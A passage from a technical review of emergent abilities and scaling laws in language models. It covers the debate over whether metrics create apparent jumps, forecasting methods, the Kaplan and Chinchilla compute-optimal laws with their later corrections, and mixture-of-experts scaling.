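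Austin and colleagues provide a more direct test because they prompted and fine-tuned the same three models. The models had to answer maths questions by writing short programs, either in Python or in a specialised notation that they had probably never seen. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Parameters | Python, prompted | Python, fine-tuned | Special notation, prompted | Special notation, fine-tuned |
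|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12.5 | 74.7 | 16.5 | 79.0 |
| 68 billion | 22.3 | 79.5 | 16.8 | 82.8 |
| 137 billion | 33.4 | 81.2 | 16.7 | 83.8 |

In Python, the gap between the smallest and largest models is 21 points with prompting and 6.5 with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model solves more than twice as many problems as the prompted 137-billion-parameter one. In the special notation, larger models show no advantage with prompting but a modest one with fine-tuning.

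This fits the objection well, but fine-tuning used about 19,000 problems, enough to teach a model a good deal it didn't know. For the team's other programming test, fine-tuning used only 374, which leaves less room for teaching. It still helped models of most sizes by a similar amount, and larger models kept their lead, so their lead on that test isn't only a matter of guessing what the tester wants. Nostalgebraist responds to the worry about teaching that adjusting a small subset of a model's parameters works nearly as well as adjusting them all, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had to build new abilities.

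The objection matters most for thresholds. If a small model has an ability that prompting fails to bring out, a jump in scores marks the size at which the prompt starts working. (Later researchers used this idea to forecast jumps by fine-tuning models too small to show them.) Word in Context may be such a case, since nostalgebraist considers the GPT-3 team's prompt for it very poor.

Nostalgebraist's forecast held up less well than the objection. The forecast was that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that scaling would achieve little, though the post was an unfinished draft that Nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed when publishing it. Within a year, PaLM solved more than half of the math word problems in GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting.

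### In-context learning as an explanation

In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its prompt to work out a task. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that in-context learning confounds tests of emergent abilities, because a model can use it to succeed at a task without having a separate ability for it. They conclude that the abilities on lists like the 2022 one come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a large model that passes a logic test with examples in its prompt hasn't acquired logical reasoning as a new skill. In-context learning itself improves fairly predictably with scale, so it wouldn't count as emergent either.

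One reply is that this mostly relabels the facts. Wei and colleagues define many of the abilities they list as doing a task with examples in the prompt, so in-context learning is part of what they claim grows with size. GPT-3's addition scores show that growth, since one example in the prompt helped the 13-billion-parameter model far more than the smallest one. A forecaster also couldn't predict from steady growth in the general skill when it will become good enough for a particular task.

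Lu and colleagues have a stronger case against the idea that each jump reveals a separate, unforeseen skill. That matters for safety, because a single skill that responds to instructions is easier to anticipate than dozens of unrelated ones. A press release from their university, TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), goes further and reports no evidence that language models are beginning to think in a complex way. The study examines what explains scores on listed tasks, so it can't settle whether models are beginning to think that way, and it covers none of the models that companies have since trained specifically to reason.

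### The same tasks at 2026 sizes

Models can now solve school maths problems with far fewer parameters than the 2022 results suggested. In tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored nearly three times as high on GSM8K as the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had with chain-of-thought prompting. The 2-billion-parameter model beat PaLM's 56.9 percent with about 1/270 as many parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 86.5 percent.

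GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some of this improvement may come from training on similar problems or on the test itself. The prompts also differed. But neither explanation supports a fixed threshold of around 100 billion parameters. If more or better training lets a 4-billion-parameter model solve most of these problems, then the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 1.6 percent because of its training, not because of a limit set by its size.

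The number of parameters needed for instruction following fell even sooner. FLAN needed 68 billion in 2021, and an encoder–decoder model did something similar with 11 billion soon afterwards. By early 2022, contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3.

Size still matters within a model family, as the steep rise in Qwen3.5's scores from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters shows, but the rise now happens at different sizes. A threshold such as "68 billion parameters" describes one family of models, with its training data, prompts and gaps between sizes. Some tasks may still have a true minimum, particularly those that depend on storing many facts, but a large model's success doesn't show where it is. Finding it would require small models trained as well as anyone knows how, and few were available for the 2022 list.

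## Re-scoring the same answers with other metrics

The thresholds in the 2022 results vary with model family, training and prompt. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the thresholds also depend on the metric. They rescored the same model answers with different metrics. If a jump disappears when only the metric changes, the original metric must have produced at least part of it.

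### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that loss on the tokens of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of the correct token, p, then rises smoothly too. An exact-match test gives a point only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match = pᴸ.

Token edit distance, a more lenient metric, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

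| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 55% | 0.6 |

If these rows were four models of increasing size, the last column would show steady progress. The first two models would seem almost unable to do the task on exact match with 30 tokens, while the fourth would succeed more than half the time.

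A small test makes this worse. The first model's true success rate on 30-token answers is 0.124 percent, so a 100-item test has an 88 percent chance of showing no successes, from (1 − 0.00124)¹⁰⁰. A tester would need about 2,400 items to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Multiple-choice grading has a similar effect on single questions. The model gets a point if it assigns the highest probability to the right option. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of accuracy as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a cut-off. But a test score averages many questions, so it jumps only if many of them cross the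 cut-off at about the same model size.

The formula for exact match also limits what the metric can explain. Since pᴸ = exp(−L × loss), exact match rises from 10 to 90 percent when L × loss falls from 2.30 to 0.105, a 22-fold fall in loss whatever the answer's length. If loss follows a power law, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. Longer answers look more emergent because the flat stretch near zero falls within the range of model sizes that people tested.

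### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's API. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on answers with four or five digits, but token edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved steadily.

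The researchers then generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, got some answers right. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that the plots with extra questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 look modest. This objection is only partly fair, because a logarithmic axis is the natural way to distinguish 0.1 percent from zero, and the formula predicts a steep rise in accuracy. The survey's stronger objection is that there are no error bounds or statistical tests of fit. With only four model sizes, a smooth curve and one with a sharp bend could look the same.

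In the second set of tests, on BIG-bench, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo calculated breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score, for combinations of task, metric and model family. They argue that if the jumps came from the tasks, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, only 4 of the 39 did, and multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

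The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If they produced nine in ten of its results, most jumps would appear under them anyway. The survey also criticises the cut-off for emergence, a score of 100, as too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5, and GPT-3's two-digit addition, which scores 33, would also miss the cut-off. But Wei's list doesn't depend on the cut-off and gives almost the same count of metrics.

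Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo add that some curves will jump by chance when researchers look at enough of them. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and estimate around a million combinations. Their figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough for some curves to jump by chance.

BIG-bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so the researchers could re-score them. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade and found no jump under the Brier score. This is direct evidence about the LaMDA family, but according to the survey, it covers only three tasks, and on one of them, a test of Swahili proverbs, LaMDA's scores hadn't jumped under the original metric either.

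A model's Brier score can also improve without the model getting better at the task. Suppose a small model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.9. Its Brier score averages 0.41. A larger model that gives both options 0.5 scores 0.25, although it is no better at identifying the answer. Part of a smooth improvement could therefore come from models becoming less overconfident. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice exams, models did no better than if they had given every option equal probability, even by Brier score, until their pre-training loss had fallen far enough.

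In the third set of tests, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The score jumped when they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when the researchers counted a group of images as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly.

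These experiments show that a metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. A real jump would look the same when plotted with that metric, so the experiments don't show that any particular jump in a language model arose this way.

### What the paper claims

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo weakened their conclusion between versions. In an early abstract of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they called existing claims of emergence "creations of the researcher's analyses". In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final conference version, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

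In the final version's limitations section, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim only that some of the emergent abilities reported so far appear to be mirages, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They accept that other abilities may really appear abruptly, for example because a task needs several skills that only larger networks have fully learned. They also acknowledge that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, the source of many of the reported cases.

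The paper assumes that models improve steadily as they get larger, so it doesn't dispute that larger models are more capable. It recommends continuous metrics for forecasting, and much larger test sets for anyone who prefers exact match, but it doesn't claim that exact match is a bad metric.

### Users often need the whole answer

Wei replied that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is arbitrary and doesn't help measure whether a model can add. In the survey's example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

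*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several things to go right in a row, so success at them also rises sharply. Slides from a Stanford reading group express similar doubt that the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is partly about which metric reflects mastery of a task, a question mathematics can't settle.

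People who make this reply accept Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's mechanism but dispute its importance. Both sides can be right, because they are asking different questions. Someone worried about a dangerous skill needs to know when a model will reach the pass mark. Someone asking whether larger networks work in a new way should look at a continuous measure of performance, because a sudden rise in passes is poor evidence of such a change.

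The same arithmetic can also make a large improvement look small. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps at which a model's chance of a perfect record drops to one half. If each step succeeds with probability p, that number is ln(0.5)/ln(p). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases it tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

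They tested this with a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The test covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

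Most of these models would have scored the same on a test of single steps, so the advantage of size shows up only under the stricter metric. Runs can also get longer without a larger model. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base and trained to reason before answering, managed more than 100.

### Token errors are not independent

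In a footnote, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that token errors aren't independent, but they say the formula still matches the reported jumps qualitatively. For a single question, the formula requires less independence than it seems to, because the probability that a model generates a particular answer is always the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the correct earlier tokens. The problem comes from using one average p for every token and every question.

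Suppose a test has two questions, and the model's total loss is 0 on the first, which it is certain to get right, and 6 on the second. The average is 3, which gives an estimated exact-match score of exp(−3), or about 5 percent. The actual expected score is about 50 percent, because the model always gets the first question right. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore make the exact-match score higher than an estimate calculated from the average loss, and they tend to spread its rise over a wider range of model sizes.

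Errors can also cause further errors. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, models made more mistakes on later turns. Larger models were no less prone to this, although models trained to reason before answering were not affected. Assuming a constant p therefore overestimates how well many models do on long tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how accuracy depends on length, using about 200,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 did eight repetitive tasks, such as addition and reversing a list. The formula with independent errors did not fit well. Raju and Netrapalli instead assume that small errors in how the model attends to earlier tokens build up with length, and that the output goes wrong once their total crosses a limit. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount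 of noise and q for the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × length²)).

If a model is right 90 percent of the time at length 10, the new formula gives 23 percent accuracy at length 30, while independent errors would give 73 percent. The formula fitted most of the data closely, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

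These results undermine the formula pᴸ but support the broader idea that a small, steady change in noise can produce a large change in the share of perfect answers. On long tasks, the effect may be stronger than Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assumed. However, Raju and Netrapalli varied task length, not model size, so their curve doesn't show how accuracy changes as a model family grows.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

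Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument in 2022. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match can make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered the choice of metric at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. The cut-off in multiple-choice grading can account for some of those jumps.

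Wei replies to the mirage paper by pointing to tasks where scores on several metrics with partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. But a jump under BLEU or ROUGE-L-Sum, which both give partial credit, could still come from the scoring. BLEU, a common score for translations, multiplies its scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum drops steeply when the error rate per token goes from 5 to 10 percent.

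Wei's better example is a task that involves writing text in the International Phonetic Alphabet. On this task, the loss itself has a large kink as models grow. The mirage argument depends on loss changing smoothly, so re-scoring can't explain this case.

Wei also mentions tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise. The fall is hard to attribute to exact match, because pᴸ falls only when p does, so the answers themselves must have got worse. The metric may still exaggerate how suddenly they recover.

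Newer studies have looked for jumps in continuous measures. The survey describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models below a certain size memorised almost nothing from the biographies, while larger ones began to learn them. This transition appeared in the loss as well as in the number of facts recalled. It is strong evidence against a purely metric explanation because it depends on model size, while most of the other evidence comes from changes during the training of a single model.

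In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, using ten random starting points for each size. On a simple task of repeating part of a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then shot up between two saved checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. The timing varied with the starting point, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

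Even a plot of probability can hide early progress. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 100 is a large improvement in loss, but both values look like zero on a linear axis. A plot of loss would be more convincing.

The random starting points may reconcile the two sides. If each model learns a task suddenly, but the chance of having learned it by the end of training rises gradually with size, an average over many runs will look smooth. Companies usually train one large model per size, so their plots can show a jump where the average has none. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* supports this explanation. It found that models of the same size fell into separate successful and unsuccessful groups, and that these groups remained under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in the answer.

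*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a small model produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. That seems right, although nobody has checked the whole 2022 list to count how many cases the choice of metric explains.

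### Smooth afterwards, but unpredictable beforehand

Wei also defends the claim that emergence is unpredictable. He writes that finding a smooth metric would matter a great deal if it made it possible to predict exact match in a larger model, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei says other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

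Wei responds similarly to the objections that jumps come from the logarithmic axis or from testing too few model sizes. In one of his examples, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis. He accepts that the curve might look continuous with enough intermediate sizes, but points out that anyone who extrapolated from the flat part would still miss the rise.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to make such forecasts by measuring very low success rates. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice or reaches 100,000 attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives an estimate of the success rate. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts would score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil gives it a score that can be compared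 with a slightly better model's.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using up to 20 tokens of text per parameter. Data therefore grew along with size, and the results can't separate the two. If loss falls as a power of N, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α)),

where c and α are constants for the task. This is the exact-match formula again, with answer length absorbed into c. It makes log(−log(success rate)) a straight line against log N, so the researchers could fit the line to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and extend it to 2.4 billion. They did this once for each test as a whole, and once by fitting each question separately and averaging the results. The table gives success rates in percent.

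| Test | Actual, 2.4 billion | Forecast, whole test | Forecast, by question | Error, by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions, first series | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 | 0.05% |
| Writing Python functions, second series | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 | 19% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the error of 0.05 percent, the best of the four. The forecasts extend only to a model 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for fitting, and its success rates are all still below 6 percent, so nobody had to predict a jump from near zero to a high score. But the film test is a well-known example of emergence, and small models that would have scored zero on it in an ordinary test turned out to be improving steadily. This supports the part of the mirage argument about small test sets. The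 method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide such low success rates.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that metrics explain emergence, because switching to a smooth metric doesn't explain why exact match rises suddenly. That objection is weaker than it sounds, since the formula they fit explains such a rise in the same way Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do.

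Their stronger evidence comes from eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, which a model has to work out from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster compared with the straight line. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers couldn't determine the shape of the curve.

Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest step then limits the model, so progress slows relative to the line. Acceleration could occur if a network contains several ways of solving the task and a faster-improving one eventually takes over. They tested this idea only by fitting a curve, which they admit is superficial, and each task had just 20 questions. They say they can fit these accelerating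 curves but not yet predict them.

The same check works on GPT-3's two-digit addition with fifty examples in the prompt. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 8.9, 11.9 and 55.5 percent, and the negative logarithms of those scores are 2.42, 2.13 and 0.59. Had the trend between the first two models continued, the third would have scored about 14 percent. Answer length can't explain the gap, because it multiplies all three logarithms by the same factor.

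Exact match alone therefore doesn't explain this jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could not have seen it, because the four models they tested didn't include the one with 13 billion parameters. The jump could still be partly luck, since OpenAI trained only one model of each size. GPT-3's method of selecting answers may also have contributed. A model that always gives its most likely answer can switch from wrong to right after a very small change in probability, as it can on a multiple-choice question.

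## Training experiments that separate size from data and computation

In most of the comparisons so far, data or computation varied along with size. The largest LaMDA model was trained on several times as much text as the smaller ones, and GPT-3's training compute rose with its parameter count. Researchers can separate these factors by training hundreds of models and changing one factor at a time. They usually measure loss, which avoids the dispute over metrics but leaves open whether loss predicts sudden gains on particular tasks.

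### Two laws for loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings. When they trained each model on the same large body of text until its loss had nearly stopped falling, the results followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Since the text was the same, the added parameters caused this reduction. Their arrangement in the network matters much less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By the formula, a 3 percent difference in loss corresponds to about a 1.5-fold difference in parameters, which is small when model sizes span a factor of two million.

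The team also found that the best model size for a compute budget C rises as C^0.73, so ten times as much compute should go to a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on less than twice as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Developers kept adding parameters while training each model on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached different advice after training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the loss as a sum:

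L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She ordered a", many words are reasonable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term towards zero but leaves the last one untouched, so a model trained on too little text stays limited however large it is. (Kaplan and colleagues' law has no floor like E, though they noted that loss must level off eventually.)

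Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how best to divide compute between model size and training data in three ways. They traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training runs, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute to find the best one, and they fitted the formula above. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times as much compute should go toward 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

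### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 exam subjects, 5 examples) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
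| BIG-bench (62 tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory, 5 examples) | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, 64 examples) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla recalled more facts than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so Gopher's size wasn't limiting its recall. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. These include formal logic, college mathematics, mathematical induction and logical arguments, which may hint that size helps more with mathematics and logic, but results on single tasks are noisy and nobody has shown that the pattern is real.

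The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effects of size and data, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokeniser and the mixture of text, and it had only these two runs at full scale. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was also more likely to include test material, although Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests where they thought this was less of a concern. Its ten-point lead on BIG-bench is still hard to explain by these differences, and is the opposite of what one would predict from parameter count.

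LaMDA, like Gopher, had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens for its largest model, well below the 430 to 768 billion implied by other sources. All of these figures give between one and six tokens per parameter. By the 20-token rule, the training compute Google estimated for LaMDA would have been better used on a model with about 54 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The 137-billion-parameter PT model is therefore a poor guide to the best dialogue that amount of compute could have produced.

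### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had fallen.

That explanation proved mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then changed one part of the method at a time, using more than 900 training runs and two collections of web text. The table shows how the exponent for the best model size fell.

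| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning training settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The right comparison for the starting exponents is 0.88, Kaplan and colleagues' value before a correction lowered it to 0.73. They had left out the computation in the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. Leaving it out understates total computation by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and about 90 percent for the smallest.

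The warm-up is the early part of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the older setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more text than the best small models needed in total. With little computation, the best model therefore seemed to be smaller and to need more text than it really did, so the best size appeared to grow too fast as computation increased. Batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model, caused a similar problem because a fixed large batch left small models with only a few hundred adjustments.

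*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Starting from the Chinchilla formula, it recovers an exponent close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 just by leaving out embedding parameters and using model sizes as small as theirs. Two teams could therefore disagree about how valuable parameters are partly because they counted them differently.

### A large under-trained model and a small well-trained one

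The Chinchilla formula itself needed repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published plot and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, and raising a hundred billion tokens to that power magnifies the difference to about 13 percent of the data term. The other was a software setting that stopped the fitting procedure too early, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with the other two methods. The corrected one agrees with them on about 20:

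L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

This makes a direct comparison possible. The third model in the table is hypothetical, with its training text chosen so that it matches Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, 6ND | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
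| Hypothetical | 20 billion | 3.1 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.126 | 0.056 | 2.00 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from too little text. Quadrupling its parameters would lower its loss by 0.019, while quadrupling its text would lower it by 0.053. A hypothetical model trained on more text would reach Gopher's loss with a fourteenth of the parameters and about a quarter less compute.

The formula also gives the best split between N and D at a fixed budget. Raising N by 1 percent means cutting D by about 1 percent, which lowers the size penalty by α percent and raises the data penalty by β percent. The best split is therefore where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. Both products are 0.028 for Chinchilla, while for Gopher they are 0.018 for size and 0.048 for data.

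Text can't replace parameters without limit, though. Even with endless text, a model would need about 7 billion parameters to bring its size penalty below 0.182 and match Gopher. This is a minimum size in one sense, but it applies to reaching a given loss with a given kind of network and text, and loss falls smoothly as models approach that size.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but that using other counts hardly changed the 20-to-1 ratio. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in the second of the three methods, which fits a parabola to the losses at each budget. Applied to Meta's published Llama 3 data, the method gives slightly too few parameters, wasting the equivalent of 6.5 percent of the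 training budget. Fitting the whole formula largely removes the bias.

A more basic problem is that the formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that increasing size and text together lowers loss more than the separate effects would suggest. They raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k:

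L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary cut the average error in predicting larger models from 1.48 to 0.47 percent on one set of runs. The Chinchilla formula is least accurate, off by several percent, when model size and the amount of training text are most out of balance, as they are for both Gopher and the hypothetical model. A 1.5 percent error in a loss near 2 is 0.03, as large as the calculated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the measured benchmark scores are stronger evidence that Chinchilla, the smaller model, was better.

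Videau and colleagues also find that the best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ between the two formulas by a factor of 100 at the largest compute budgets, with their formula closer to the measurements. Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore a reasonable summary of the original experiments but an unreliable rule for very large budgets. Because the value of an extra parameter depends on how much text the model is trained on, no single figure captures how much of a model's performance comes from its size.

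The ratio also minimises only the computation used in training. A small model takes less computation to run, so developers often train one far past this ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes.

### More parameters with the same computation

In a dense model, every added parameter also adds computation, so the experiments above can't show which of the two lowers the loss. Mixture-of-experts models can help because they use only a few of their blocks, called experts, for each token. A small component called a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. Going from 64 experts to 128, with 2 still active per token, nearly doubles the total parameter count but barely changes the computation.

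Loss falls as a model's total parameter count grows, even if the number used for each token (the active parameters) stays fixed. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 pre-training experiments on models with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. Adding experts kept lowering the loss even when a layer had 128 times as many expert parameters as it used for any one token. Dividing a dense model's blocks into small pieces and keeping them all active made the loss worse, so the benefit comes from the extra parameters, not from the division.

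The one exception was that models with 10 or 20 million active parameters gained nothing from having experts. When Li and colleagues trained them on 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively, the results resembled those of the 50-million-parameter models, which did benefit. The apparent minimum size for benefiting from experts was therefore at least partly due to insufficient training.

Model size affects some skills differently from others, which loss alone doesn't show. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 65 billion tokens. On questions about world knowledge, the two kinds with equal total parameters did about equally well, even though the mixtures used far fewer parameters for each token. On mathematics and common sense, the mixtures did worse than dense models of the same total size, and adding active parameters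 helped more.

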